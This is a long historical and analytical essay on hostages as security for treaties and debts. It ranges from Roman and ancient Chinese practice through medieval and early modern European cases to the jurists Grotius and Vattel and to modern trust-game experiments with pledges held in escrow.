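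Historians have disagreed about whether such hostages guaranteed only the indemnity, as Eugen Täubler held, or the whole treaty, as André Aymard held. Walker examines cases where an ancient author states the purpose. A few concern money, as when Samos gave Athens hostages for its indemnity payments. More concern a full set of conditions or a promise not to fight again. Latin authors also call hostages *fides* (good faith), their word for the promise itself. Thijs, in *Hostages of Rome* (2016), considers the money-only theory refuted, and on this evidence he is right.

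How long hostages were held may still have depended on how long payments were due. The Aetolians owed hostages for exactly as long as they owed payments. When Rome rewarded Philip V of Macedon for his help in 191 BC, it returned his son and cancelled his remaining debt at the same time. Walker suspects that hostages were generally held until the debt ended, but calls the idea speculative. If so, the hostages secured the whole treaty, but only until the last instalment, and obligations with no end date were unsecured after that.

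Hostages may have held Carthage back, but the date of their release can't be used to prove it. Carthage put up with years of encroachment by its neighbour Numidia. Then in 152 BC, about when its fifty years of payments ended, it expelled its pro-Numidian party and began to resist. Walker infers that Rome had just sent the last hostages home. However, no source records their release, and the main evidence for its date is the change in Carthage's behaviour, so the argument would be circular.

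The replacement clauses addressed the problem that hostages lose value as security over time. Rome still held Carthaginian hostages in 168 BC, thirty-three years after the treaty. Any held since then would have been between forty-seven and sixty-three, with weakened ties to home and perhaps from families that were no longer important. Walker therefore argues that Rome must have replaced the hostages from time to time, although the surviving terms contain no replacement clause.

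Those who gave hostages could also get some written protection, at least for short periods. In 197 BC Philip V handed over 200 talents of silver and several hostages, including his young son Demetrius, in return for a four-month truce to negotiate a peace. The Roman commander, Flamininus, agreed to return both the money and the hostages if Rome refused to ratify a treaty.

### Exchanges between equals

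Walker found no historical case in which Rome exchanged hostages with another state as an equal. Exchanging hostages meant acknowledging the other side's equal standing, which Rome rarely did. Exchanges are scarce across the whole record, making up 2 of the 101 incidents in the table above where the age group is known. Several of the exchanges Walker describes were between Rome's enemies, who needed one another's help and could not dictate terms.

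The Greek historian Polybius gives the fullest surviving description. In 168 BC Perseus of Macedon, who was at war with Rome, wanted an alliance with Genthius, a king in Illyria on the Adriatic coast. They proceeded as follows.

1. A Macedonian envoy, Hippias, negotiated preliminary terms. Perseus accepted them and sent another envoy with instructions.
2. Genthius swore an oath of alliance, then sent the Illyrian hostages and an envoy of his own to Perseus.
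3. Perseus swore his oath, accepted the Illyrian hostages and sent Macedonian hostages to Genthius.
4. Perseus released the agreed sum of money to Genthius's envoy.

Each king received the hostages he wanted, apparently from his own list. The order of the steps meant that Genthius, the weaker king, committed himself first and was paid last. According to the Roman historian Livy, Perseus sent a small advance, told the men carrying the rest to travel slowly, and called the money back once Genthius had arrested two Roman envoys and could no longer change sides. Genthius held Macedonian hostages, but harming them would have lost him his only ally and endangered the Illyrians whom Perseus held.

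Some Greek states placed hostages with a third party, a form of escrow. *Roman Conduct toward Foreign Hostages*, Walker's chapter on custody, lists 22 Greek cases with a known place of detention, and in six of them a third party held the hostages. When creditors and debtors in the Aetolian League were close to civil war in 173 BC, both groups gave hostages, who stayed in Corinth. The third party was not always neutral. The Achaean League, another Greek federation, arranged for hostages from Messene to stay in Sparta, Messene's old enemy. Rome never used a third party because, Walker argues, it never dealt with the other side on equal terms.

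Hostages held in escrow could not secure a badly defined promise. Eumenes, king of Pergamum in Asia Minor, offered to try to make peace between Perseus and Rome for money, with hostages on Crete as security for his efforts. The deal fell through, and Walker thinks this was just as well, because nobody could have judged whether Eumenes had tried hard enough.

A side that gave hostages and received none in return had little recourse if the holder behaved badly. The town of Oropus gave hostages to Athens in the 150s BC on the written condition that they would come home if Athens broke the agreement. Athenian settlers then harmed some of the townspeople. Athens denied responsibility, and Oropus had to seek outside help, which it got through bribery. In Syria, the general Tryphon promised to free Jonathan Maccabaeus, the leader of Judaea, in exchange for Jonathan's two children as hostages. Tryphon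 took the children and killed Jonathan anyway.

### The Caudine Forks

In 321 BC the Samnites, a people of the southern Apennines, trapped a Roman army in a pass called the Caudine Forks. The Roman officers secured the army's release by promising peace and handing over 600 cavalrymen as hostages. According to Livy, the hostages were to be killed if Rome broke the agreement. Rome repudiated the agreement anyway. It sent the officers who had sworn the oath back to the Samnites, who refused to take them, and declared that it had no further obligation.

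Livy defends this on legal grounds. He says the officers had given only a *sponsio*, a personal guarantee that the Roman people had not ratified, while a *foedus*, or full treaty, would have bound the whole nation. He cites the hostages as proof, since a properly sworn *foedus* would not have needed any. Walker points out that Livy elsewhere uses *foedus* for at least four agreements with hostages, including the treaties with the Aetolians and Antiochus. The distinction therefore seems to have been made just for this case.

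The fate of the 600 hostages is uncertain. Walker's *The Termination of Hostageship* calls the repudiation "alleged" and concludes that the Samnite response is unknown. Livy writes that a Roman army soon recovered all the hostages alive from the town of Luceria, but this is part of a series of revenge victories that many modern historians think Roman writers invented. If the basic story is true, the Samnites made a poor trade by releasing an entire army in return for 600 men whom the Roman government was willing to lose.

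Later Roman behaviour supports this reading. Roman law made it a capital crime to hand a citizen over to an enemy. In 107 BC a Gallic people, the Tigurini, defeated a Roman army, and the senior surviving officer, Popillius, gave them hostages and half the baggage so that the rest of the troops could leave safely. A Roman court convicted him. In 218 BC the Boii of northern Italy captured Roman land commissioners, hoping to trade them for the Boian hostages Rome held. Rome refused, and the commissioners remained captives until the war ended. Walker concludes that Rome considered individuals, however distinguished, more expendable than its reputation for supremacy. Such a state can hardly use its citizens as a pledge, because others can see that losing them would not change its policy.

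### Did hostages prevent breaches?

In the *Conclusion*, Walker counts about 35 revolts after hostages were delivered among the 218 historical cases, or 16.1 per cent. The figure is 27.1 per cent for Julius Caesar's campaigns in Gaul, where the record is more detailed. Walker treats the remaining cases, at least 70 per cent, as ones in which hostages succeeded in preventing revolt.

That gives hostages too much credit, because most of those who gave them had just lost a war and might have kept the peace anyway, and there is no comparable group of defeated peoples who gave no hostages. Walker admits this about individual cases. Philip V stayed loyal to Rome while his son was there, but nobody can show that he did so because of his son. The record may also understate how well hostages worked, because ancient historians had more reason to mention them when a revolt followed.

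Better evidence that hostages were more than a formality comes from givers who tried to get them back before rebelling. In 441 or 440 BC the Samians secretly removed their hostages from Lemnos, where Athens had placed them, and only then broke openly with Athens. Asander, the governor of Caria in Asia Minor, did the same with his brother in 313 BC. In 43 BC the Judaean leader Malichus planned to free his son from Tyre before revolting, but a rival informed on him and Roman officers killed him.

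Walker also lists seven cases in which an ancient writer credits hostages with affecting a decision. The clearest is from Spain, where tribes did not rise against Carthage while it held their relatives. Carthage lost this hold on the tribes in 209 BC, when the Roman general Scipio captured the city of Cartagena, where the hostages were kept, and returned them to tribes that agreed to support Rome.

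The sources rarely reveal what happened to hostages after a breach. Of all the historical revolts against Rome, Walker finds the hostages' fate in only three:

- In 152 BC a Spanish people, the Nergobriges, attacked Roman troops during negotiations. The Roman commander imprisoned the hundred horsemen they had given him.
- In 149 BC Carthage defied Rome after handing over 300 hostages. They spent the rest of their lives in honourable custody in Italy.
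- In 73 or 72 BC Sertorius, a Roman general fighting against his own government in Spain, killed some of the local nobles' sons in his keeping and sold others into slavery after their tribes deserted him.

Thijs doubts that even these examples are representative. He argues that the horsemen were not formal hostages and that a rebel's conduct is poor evidence of normal Roman practice. He also dismisses an early story in which Rome executed hostages from the Volscians, a neighbouring people, because the executions came after the revolt had ended. He concludes that hostages often failed to keep the peace and that Rome seldom punished them severely. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the probability of forfeit was low, and only a very valuable pledge could make up for that.

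Carrying out the threat could also defeat its purpose. In 212 BC hostages from Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in southern Italy, escaped from Rome with the help of a Tarentine envoy. The Romans caught them, whipped them and threw them from a cliff. Their outraged relatives then took both cities over to Rome's enemy Hannibal, and Rome had no hostages left to stop them.

The Carthaginian case of 149 BC shows a different weakness. Carthage delivered 300 young nobles within thirty days, hoping to avoid a war but worried that Rome had set no conditions for their return. Polybius assumed the war was over when he heard that Carthage had agreed to give them. Rome then demanded that the Carthaginians abandon their city, and they chose to fight. Hostages deter a breach only if the giver would still have something worth having after keeping the promise, and Rome raised its terms until Carthage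 would not. Rome destroyed Carthage three years later, but the hostages survived.

Rome went on taking hostages for centuries, even though they seem to have been unreliable. Walker concludes that they must have worked. Thijs argues that they also served the ambitions of Roman generals. A commander could lead noble hostages through the streets in his triumph, the victory procession that the Senate granted, as proof that he had won the war. In 197 BC the Senate refused a triumph to Quintus Minucius, who had no hostages to show for the Ligurian surrenders he claimed. Both explanations could be true, but Thijs's means that the custom's survival is weak evidence that hostages made states keep their promises.

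### Women as hostages

Until Augustus, Rome almost always demanded men and boys as hostages. According to his biographer Suetonius, Augustus tried to take women from certain barbarian peoples because he felt that these peoples disregarded male hostages. Aymard argues that they were Germans. The practice was new to Rome, but Greek states had been taking women since at least 303 BC.

Thijs rightly says of this passage that the hostages' sex would not have mattered if they had been purely symbolic. Augustus had evidently noticed that a pledge Romans thought valuable was worth too little to the people who gave it. Suetonius writes only that Augustus tried the change, so it is unclear whether it helped. He adds that Augustus always let these peoples replace their hostages as often as they liked.

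### Princes educated at Rome

Hostages could also affect how the state that gave them behaved after they went home. A boy who spent years at Rome might become a king who had friends there and no wish to fight it. In the model, this reduces the temptation to break a promise, whereas the threat to a hostage increases the penalty for breaking it.

Rome treated its royal hostages well. It built a house at public expense for Antiochus, the son of Antiochus III. He later became king of Syria as Antiochus IV, and one of his envoys told the Senate that Rome had treated Antiochus as a king rather than a hostage. He never openly opposed Roman policy, and he puzzled his subjects by canvassing for office in the Roman manner.

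Demetrius, the son of Philip V of Macedon, was about ten when he became a hostage in Rome, and he went home after six years. He later returned to Rome as his father's envoy and defended him badly, but the Senate acquitted Philip as a favour to Demetrius. Roman envoys then flattered Demetrius in Macedonia and hinted that he should be the next king. His half-brother Perseus accused him of treason, and Philip had Demetrius killed. Perseus therefore became the next king and went to war with Rome.

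The other Demetrius was a grandson of Antiochus III and replaced Antiochus IV as the Syrian hostage. He told the senators that he thought of them as fathers and of their sons as brothers, and asked them to let him go home and claim his throne. His friend Polybius thought his case was sound. The Senate refused because it preferred a weaker king in Syria, so in 162 BC Demetrius escaped with Polybius's help. As king he still tried to stay on good terms with Rome, but the Senate encouraged rivals against him, and he died fighting one of them.

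Walker believes that Rome took hostages partly to turn foreign princes into friendly kings, but concedes that no ancient source says so and the evidence is circumstantial. Thijs thinks this result was a welcome accident. He asks why, if Rome wanted friendly kings, it did not take eldest sons, who were certain to rule. That is a strong objection to the idea of a plan, though it does not rule out the effect, which was certainly unreliable. Several princes from Parthia, Rome's great rival in the east, grew up at Rome and then could not hold their thrones, partly because their own people found them foreign. Philip II of Macedon learned much of his military strategy as a hostage in Thebes, and used it to defeat the Thebans in 338 BC.

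### Zhou and Zheng

China has a much earlier example of a mutual exchange. The *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle probably compiled in the fourth century BC, describes a quarrel in 720 BC between the king of Zhou and the ruler of Zheng, who was formally his subject and his chief minister. The king had begun to share the minister's powers with another lord. When the ruler of Zheng complained, the king denied it, and the two exchanged sons as hostages to restore trust. The king died that year, and his court prepared to give the other lord the post. Zheng sent troops to seize royal grain from one district and then another, while its ruler's son was still a hostage in Zhou.

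According to the chronicle, hostages are useless if good faith does not come from the heart, and people who treat each other with consideration and keep to proper ritual do not need them. This is too strong as a general rule, since the Samians took trouble to recover their hostages before they rebelled. But it fits Zhou and Zheng, because neither side seems to have believed that the other would harm a prince. Four years after the exchange, the heir of Zheng was still at the royal court, and the ruler of a neighbouring state wanted him as a son-in-law.

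## Case histories from medieval and early modern Europe

Medieval rulers had much the same reasons as the courts of Zhou and Zheng to think a hostage prince was safe. In *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, Kosto (2012) follows the practice from late antiquity to the Hundred Years War of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. He finds that hostages were given by their own side under agreements that rulers often broke, and that holders rarely killed the hostages afterwards, although the guarantee in principle depended on the threat to their lives.

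It is harder to say how rarely hostages were killed. *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times*, a post by the pseudonymous history blogger Beach Combing (2012), attributes to Kosto a count of about thirty killings in 1,500 cases, or 2 per cent. The post also places Richard III at the siege of Acre, centuries before he was born, so the figure may be wrong too. Even if it is right, it doesn't measure how likely a hostage was to be killed after a breach, because many of the 1,500 agreements may never have been broken. If rulers broke one in five, thirty killings would amount to 10 per cent of the breaches.

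Some holders did kill their hostages. In 1191 Richard I had about 2,700 Muslim hostages killed outside Acre when Saladin missed a payment due under the city's terms of surrender. In Ireland, Diarmait of Leinster gave his son Conchobar to Ruaidrí of Connacht and then rebelled. Ruaidrí warned him the first time and sent him the boy's head the second. Diarmait's Norman allies had already landed, and the killing did not make them leave.

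Most holders refrained from killing their hostages. *War In History Volume 20, Number 3 presents a review of Hostages* (2014), a blog's summary of an academic review of Kosto's book, mentions one possible reason, that a dead hostage is worth nothing. Holders could still ransom, exchange or marry off the hostages they kept alive.

### Why the practice lasted

Rulers went on demanding hostages for a thousand years, even though hostages seldom suffered when a promise was broken. Kosto argues that they did so because hostages had many uses besides securing promises. The jacket of *Hostages in the Middle Ages* describes them "not as simple pledges, but as a political institution" whose uses changed as medieval society did.

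Before about 1000, giving a hostage mainly showed who ranked above whom and tied leading families together. Lavelle, in *Perceiving and Personifying Status and Submission in Pre-Viking England*, points to an Irish law code from around 700 that graded rulers partly by the hostages they held and where they kept them. Irish used the same word for hostageship and the lower kind of clientship. Holders also liked to display their hostages. Bennett and Weikert relate that after his coronation in 1066, William the Conqueror took leading Englishmen on a tour of his lands in France "like hostages", years before the real conquest of England.

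From the eleventh century, women served as hostages more often, townspeople stood for whole communities, and hostages secured debts as well as treaties. Lavelle quotes Kosto's description of the later practice as "more de-individualized, commercialized, and bureaucratic". Holders also found other uses for hostages. According to Kaljusaar's *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation*, the pope ordered the citizens of Riga in the thirteenth-century Baltic to hand local hostages to his vice-legate, who was to use them to spread the faith, among other purposes.

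This explanation is persuasive, but the threat to hostages could still matter. In earlier work on England from the ninth to the eleventh century, Lavelle himself thought that violence lay behind the use of hostages, at a time when English kings had to make agreements with Vikings who did not share their expectations. One contributor to Bennett and Weikert's volume sees Danish rule in Norway as resting on hostages who would be killed or maimed if their people resisted. The two views are compatible, since a ruler could want hostages for display and also hope that his neighbour would worry about them. But if display was enough to keep the custom going, its long survival is little evidence of how well it secured promises. Thijs raised the same difficulty about Rome.

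### Conditional hostages

A conditional hostage stayed at home and promised to enter captivity, or sometimes to pay a fixed sum, if the main party broke the agreement. *The Hostages of the Northmen* (Olsson 2019) lists this as one of four types that Kosto distinguishes. Flemish barons stood surety for their count in roughly this way in twelfth-century treaties between the kings of England and the counts of Flanders. Early Irish law had a similar figure, the *aitire* or "between-man", whom Lavelle describes as a guarantor that a lord could claim as a hostage for ten days if compensation after a dispute went unpaid.

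Nobody had to feed and guard a conditional hostage for years, and a giver who kept his promise ran little risk of losing hostages anyway, because the holder had none to keep. The guarantors also had reason to press their lord to keep his word, because they would go to prison if he broke it. But the holder was relying on a second promise to secure the first. If the lord did break his word, the holder had nobody in custody and had to hope that the guarantors would surrender themselves.

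### What famous cases leave out

Olsson reports that Kosto reviewed 325 hostage cases for the years 500 to 1000 alone. Bachrach, in a review of Bennett and Weikert's volume, writes that hostages are mentioned throughout the written sources of the Middle Ages. Most of these mentions are brief. Bennett and Weikert note that the Latin term *obses* may be the only evidence that someone was a hostage, with no record of what happened to them, and that the famous hostages were probably unlike the rest. Chroniclers had little reason to write more than a line about cases like those Olsson describes, in which two armies exchanged hostages to secure a short ceasefire and then sent them home.

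The five cases below are well known because something unusual happened in them, usually a breach or the capture of a king. Like the ancient record, they can't show how often hostages worked, because treaties that both sides quietly kept left little trace. They also can't show what the givers would have done without a pledge, and they omit bargains that never happened because one side had no hostage the other would accept. They are detailed enough, however, to show which of the six conditions for a working pledge held and which failed.

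### John Marshal's son, 1152

King Stephen and his cousin Matilda fought a long civil war over the English crown. In 1152 Stephen besieged Newbury Castle, which a minor baron named John Marshal held for Matilda. As Friedman tells the story, John offered to surrender if no relieving army came within three days. Stephen agreed, on condition that John hand over his second son, William, who was about five.

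Stephen took his army elsewhere, and John used the truce to bring in supplies and hire soldiers. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, William, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William, who probably went home after the peace of 1153. In old age, William governed England as regent for the young Henry III.

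Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated how much the boy was worth to his father. If so, the first condition failed, because John stood to lose too little. But the story fits equally well if John loved his son and risked him because he was sure Stephen was too soft-hearted to hang a child. We can't tell which from John's taunt, since a father who cared would also have had good reason to sound indifferent, to make threatening the boy seem useless.

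Friedman also notes that Stephen had nothing to gain by killing William once John had broken his promise. John might not have cheated a king known for carrying out such threats even when he gained nothing by it. That is probably true, but such a reputation takes time to build. The main source is a verse life of William from the 1220s, about seventy years after the siege, and its author may well have embellished the dialogue.

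### The Treaty of Norham, 1209

In 1209 King John of England forced the ageing William I of Scotland to accept terms at Norham, on the border. William promised peace and a large sum of money. He handed over noble hostages and sent his daughters Margaret and Isabella to England, where they were to marry John's sons Henry and Richard.

Contemporaries disagreed about whether the princesses were hostages, and historians still do. The chronicler Roger of Wendover calls them hostages. The surviving text of the treaty does not, but it doesn't mention any other hostages either, and John certainly received some. The historian A. A. M. Duncan insists that the sisters were not hostages and suggests that the Scottish payments may have been dowries. John's reasons for holding them matter most in judging the pledge. Weikert (2016), in *The Princesses who might have been Hostages*, argues that, apart from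 the planned marriages, he held them for the same reasons as the other hostages, to secure the treaty and to check Scottish aggression.

Scotland had paid most of the money by 1211, yet John kept all the hostages. He treated the sisters well. They travelled with the court in fur-lined robes, and once at Windsor he gave them fifty pounds of almonds and a hundred pounds of figs. He also used them politically. In March 1212 he knighted their brother Alexander in London, and Weikert thinks the sisters may have been there as a display of his power over their father. A month earlier William had agreed that Alexander too would marry as John saw fit. That summer John executed a number of Welsh hostages after a rising in Wales, which gave the Scots some reason to fear for their own.

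The royal marriages never took place. In Magna Carta, which rebellious barons forced John to grant in 1215, he promised to deal with the return of Alexander's sisters and the other Scottish hostages, but he soon repudiated the charter. Alexander, who had become king in 1214, then took much of northern England while the English still held his sisters. The invasion ended with his submission in December 1217, and the English had not harmed his sisters.

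By then Margaret's marriage to Henry was overdue and Isabella's soon would be. In 1219 Alexander tried to marry Margaret to the Count of Champagne, with a payment to the English king to keep the peace, but failed. In 1220 the English government promised to marry both sisters honourably or send them home. Margaret married Hubert de Burgh, the king's chief minister, who came from a family of minor landholders. Isabella married the heir to the earldom of Norfolk in 1225, when she was at least twenty-seven and he was about thirteen.

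The hostages had a mixed record as security for peace. Scotland kept the peace for six years, but it had an old and weak king for most of that time, and the hostages did not prevent an invasion when civil war in England made one attractive. The treaty failed more plainly to bind England. John and his successors kept the princesses after Scotland had paid most of what it owed, and they could do so because Scotland held nothing of theirs. The princesses were also too useful to return, since they impressed visitors at court and an English government could eventually marry them to its own supporters. The 1237 agreement, in which Alexander gave up his claims to the northern English counties, still mentioned the marriages that England had promised in 1209.

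### The Treaty of Brétigny, 1360

An English army captured King John II of France at Poitiers in 1356. Under the Treaty of Brétigny, which the two kings ratified at Calais in October 1360, France ceded large territories to Edward III of England and owed him a ransom of three million gold crowns. The first 600,000 were due before John's release, and the rest at 400,000 a year. Edward released John after receiving only part of the first sum.

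About forty nobles and about forty townsmen went as hostages in John's place. The nobles included two of the king's sons, Louis of Anjou and John of Berry, and his brother, the Duke of Orléans. Four of the townsmen came from Paris and two from each of eighteen other towns.

France soon fell behind with the payments. War and roaming bands of unemployed soldiers had ruined much of the country, so the English could not easily tell whether the French government was unable to pay or unwilling. The princes lost patience and in 1362 negotiated their own release with Edward, offering money and castles. While they waited for the terms to be carried out, Edward moved them to Calais and let them ride out for a few days at a time on their word of honour. In September 1363 Anjou rode out to see his wife, whom he had married shortly before leaving France, and refused to come back.

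In January 1364 John II returned to England and gave himself up. He died in London that April. Admirers credited him with restoring the honour that his son had lost, but he also had a ransom to renegotiate and may have returned for both reasons.

Edward did not take revenge on the hostages who had stayed. Several negotiated their release, and one, Enguerrand de Coucy, married Edward's daughter. France never paid the ransom in full, and the war resumed in 1369.

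Custody was the condition that failed most visibly. Anjou, unlike a bag of gold, could choose to leave. He was being held for a debt he had not incurred, and his guards had trusted his promise to return. Edward had relaxed the guard partly because he hoped to profit from the princes' private bargain. John's return is the best evidence in these five cases that honour could hold a king to his word when nobody could compel him. But Edward could hardly have planned on it, since Anjou had had the same upbringing and broke his promise.

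Kosto's chapter on kings' ransoms ends with a Scottish case in which the hostages gave the debtor less reason to pay. England released James I of Scotland in 1424 after eighteen years in captivity and took about twenty Scottish nobles and heirs as security for his ransom. James made one substantial payment and then stopped. His default hurt the hostages' families rather than his own, and he wanted to reduce the power of some of those families. Several hostages died in England.

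### The Treaty of Madrid, 1526

In February 1525 the army of Charles V, who ruled Spain, the Low Countries and the Holy Roman Empire, captured Francis I of France at Pavia in northern Italy. Francis was later imprisoned in Madrid. In a treaty of January 1526, he promised to hand over the duchy of Burgundy, abandon his claims in Italy and marry Charles's sister. He was to return to prison if he failed to do so.

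Charles let France choose between sending the king's two eldest sons and sending the eldest with twelve of its leading men. Louise of Savoy, the king's mother, who was governing in his absence, sent the two boys because the kingdom could not spare its commanders. As a pledge, the younger prince was worth less to the defence of France than twelve experienced men.

Charles's chancellor, Mercurino Gattinara, thought it was a mistake to release Francis before receiving Burgundy and refused to seal the treaty, but Charles went ahead. On 17 March 1526, boats from each bank met at a platform moored in the Bidasoa, the river between the two kingdoms. Francis crossed to France and his sons, aged eight and six, to Spain.

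Before he signed, Francis had secretly declared in front of witnesses that promises made in captivity would not bind him. Once he was free he kept Burgundy, and in May he joined the pope and several Italian states in a league against Charles. The pope also released him from his oath, which served both men's interests.

Charles did not kill the princes, but he made their captivity harsher. He removed their French attendants and kept them in a succession of Castilian fortresses. A French official who visited in 1529 described a dark, poorly furnished room and reported that the elder boy had forgotten his French. That August, Louise of Savoy and Charles's aunt, Margaret of Austria, negotiated a new peace at Cambrai. Charles stopped insisting on Burgundy in return for two million gold crowns, and Francis again gave up his Italian claims. Spanish officials spent months testing the coins and rejected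 about 40,000. The boys crossed back over the Bidasoa on 1 July 1530, more than four years after they had left.

Francis valued his sons, Charles held them securely, and everyone could see the breach. But breaking the promise let Francis keep Burgundy, a rich duchy on France's eastern side, and the likely penalty was only a long detention for his sons. Charles had no wish to kill the boys, so, as the theory predicts, he ransomed them back to Francis. Francis evidently preferred paying a very large ransom to keeping his word.

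The hostages did not deter Francis from breaking the treaty, but they gave Charles something to bargain with afterwards. Without them he might have got neither the money nor a second set of renunciations, although his victories in Italy in 1528 and 1529 also helped. Francis's plea of duress made the breach less damaging to him, because many rulers were ready to accept that a prisoner's promise did not count. The same argument applies to most treaties that a victor secures with hostages.

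### The Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, 1748

Two centuries later, Britain sent two peers to Paris as hostages for its promise to return Cape Breton to the French. It handed the island back in the summer of 1749, and the peers went home. The arrangement was unpopular in Britain, where critics thought it humiliating for an undefeated power to give hostages.

It's doubtful that the two peers made much difference, though the case looks encouraging because a strong state gave hostages to an equal and received none in return. New England troops had captured the fortress of Louisbourg on Cape Breton in 1745, and many colonists bitterly resented giving it up, so there was some temptation to keep it. But keeping it would have risked restarting a war that had exhausted both treasuries, with a French army still close to the Low Countries. Even without the hostages, the net temptation may therefore have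 been close to zero or negative. The forfeit was also small, since France was unlikely to do anything worse to two noblemen on parole than keep them longer.

The promise was also about as easy to secure as a promise between states can be. Britain had to do one thing, at roughly a known time, and anyone could confirm it by sailing to Louisbourg. Once Britain had returned the island, France had no further leverage over it. Britain captured the island again in 1758, in the next war, and kept it. That did not breach the 1748 promise, which was only to give the island back. The case therefore offers little guidance to a state that wants a promise of lasting restraint.

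### What the law allowed a holder to do

By 1748 jurists had spent more than a century limiting what a holder could do to a hostage. The two most influential were the Dutch scholar Hugo Grotius, who wrote *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), and the Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel, who published *The Law of Nations* in 1758, ten years after the treaty.

| Question | Grotius | Vattel |
|---|---|---|
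| May the holder kill a hostage after a breach? | The custom of nations lets it do so without punishment, but it is unjust unless the hostage himself has done serious wrong | No, because the giver pledged only the hostage's liberty |
| May the hostage flee? | Not if he has given his word to stay; otherwise he may, but his state must not keep him | He ought not to |
| Is he free once his side has performed? | Yes, but the holder might detain him over a different wrong unless the treaty provides for his return | Yes, and the holder may then keep him only for his own debts or crimes |

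Grotius traced the older, harsher rule that hostages could be killed to a belief that each person owned his life as he owned his goods, and that the state could acquire this right from him and pledge it in a treaty. He himself denied that anyone had such a right to hand over. Vattel argued more simply that the hostage should be spared because he was innocent of his sovereign's breach.

Both writers would have condemned Anjou for fleeing, because he had given his word. Grotius was more lenient toward a hostage who had made no such promise, because the hostage's state had given the holder a right to guard him but had not necessarily promised that he would cooperate. Grotius discusses Cloelia, a Roman girl who, according to legend, escaped from an Etruscan king by swimming the Tiber. He thought that she had done nothing wrong but that Rome had no right to keep her.

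The rules on release protected the state that gave the hostages. On Vattel's view, England would have had to return the hostages given at Norham as soon as Scotland had kept its promises, even if the two kings were still quarrelling over other matters. The treaty of 1748 stated when the hostages would go home, as Grotius recommended. Such rules do not prevent expropriation, but they make it a clear wrong that other states can recognise.

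The limit on killing reduced the largest forfeit a holder could threaten from a life to some years of liberty. How far this weakened the threat depends on how believable the old threat had been. Suppose a king values his son's life at 100 and a long detention at 20. If holders kill the hostage after one breach in ten, the expected forfeit is 10. If they detain him after four breaches in five, because detention is cheap and causes no scandal, it is 16, and the milder penalty deters more. (The figures are invented, but killings were rare and detention was common.)

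The jurists did remove the option of a much larger forfeit when the stakes were high. Detention might be enough to secure an island or an instalment of a debt. Charles was willing only to detain the hostages given under the Treaty of Madrid, and that was not enough to secure Burgundy.

### Why rulers stopped giving hostages

States continued to give hostages for treaties after Madrid. In 1559, when France and Spain ended their long wars at Cateau-Cambrésis, Philip II of Spain sent William of Orange, the Duke of Alba and other nobles to Paris until Spain had carried out its side of the peace. They went home soon afterwards. In the same settlement, France promised England that it would return Calais after eight years or pay 500,000 crowns, and gave hostages to secure the promise. It never returned the town, and in 1564 England released the hostages for 120,000 crowns, less than a quarter of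 the agreed sum. Like the peers of 1748, the Spanish hostages covered a short delay in carrying out agreed terms. The French hostages were supposed to secure the return of something that France badly wanted to keep, and England eventually released them for money, much as Charles had done.

After the sixteenth century such cases became steadily rarer between European powers. Herrmann and Palmieri argue that a king's son lost his special value once sovereignty belonged to a whole people. This explains the disappearance of princes well, but not so well the disappearance of hostages altogether. Neither the townsmen who went to England in 1360, who stood for their communities, nor the two peers of 1748 were royal. If ordinary subjects could once represent a town, it isn't obvious why they could not later represent a nation. The dates do not fit neatly either, since the practice was already declining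 well before the French Revolution put the nation in place of the king.

Changes in law and morals are another possible reason the practice ended. By Vattel's time it was hard to defend making an innocent person suffer for his ruler's breach, and a threat that the holder may not lawfully carry out is weaker security. But the custom had survived for centuries before the jurists objected, even though holders rarely killed hostages. A low risk of death therefore can't have been enough to end it, though the new doctrine may have helped.

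A third explanation is that states found better ways to secure promises. Resident ambassadors could report on whether a treaty was being carried out, other powers could guarantee it, and states with standing armies and public credit could pledge a garrisoned town or a sum of money instead of a person. Kosto's evidence complicates this explanation. Hostageship became more varied from the eleventh century, just as written law and finance were spreading and should have made it unnecessary, and rulers used both for several centuries.

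The third explanation still seems the strongest for the period after 1600, because it accounts for both what replaced hostages and the faults seen in earlier cases. Unlike a hostage, a town could not break parole, grow up or die of a fever, and a holder that kept it after a breach gained something of value without harming anyone. The decline of dynastic rule probably made the change easier by making princes less valuable as hostages. The evidence for all three explanations is mostly timing, and they overlap too much for timing to distinguish between them.

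## Experiments and statistical studies of pledges

Historical cases can't show what a giver would have done without a pledge, but experimenters can test this by letting some people post a pledge but not others. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a commitment device*, set out a model of when a pledge should work and tested it on several scenarios. Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, also ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Later researchers varied the size of the pledge, who chose it, and who received it after a breach.

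### A pledge in escrow

Bracht and Feltovich (2007) recruited 288 people in Britain, most of them undergraduates, for *Efficiency in the trust game*. Each round paired an investor with an allocator. The investor could keep 2 units of money or hand them to the allocator, in which case they grew to 8. The allocator then either split the 8 evenly or kept it all, so his temptation was the extra 4 units he would get by keeping everything. Handing over the money paid off for the investor on average only if the allocator would split more than half the time.

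Everyone first played five rounds of this basic game. Investors trusted 54 per cent of the time, but allocators honoured that trust in only 36 per cent of cases. Ten more rounds followed, and in most sessions these began with a pledge. The allocator put an amount in escrow, which he forfeited if he took all 8 and got back otherwise. The investor never received the forfeited money, so the pledge could deter the allocator from taking everything but could not compensate her if he did. In some sessions he could choose a pledge of 0 or 3, and in others 0, 3 or 6. In the remaining sessions with pledges, a computer assigned the amount.

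According to the theory, a pledge of 6 should be enough because it exceeds the temptation of 4, and a pledge of 3 should make no difference at all. Investors met a different allocator in each of the ten rounds and never learned who it was, so allocators had little chance to build a reputation. These are the results for the sessions without pledges and those where allocators chose for themselves:

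| Pledges available | Pledge posted | How often allocators chose it | Investors who trusted | Allocators who then kept faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40% | 41% |
| 0 or 3 | 0 | 23% | 14% | 0 of 9 |
| 0 or 3 | 3 | 77% | 59% | 39% |
| 0, 3 or 6 | 0 | 10% | 12% | 1 of 3 |
| 0, 3 or 6 | 3 | 14% | 23% | 3 of 8 |
| 0, 3 or 6 | 6 | 76% | 92% | 97% |

The large pledge worked almost exactly as the model predicts. It worked just as well when the computer imposed it, with all 103 investors trusting the allocators and 98 of the allocators keeping faith. The losers of wars mostly gave treaty hostages under duress, and this result suggests that such hostages could still serve as security even if they were not a sign of goodwill.

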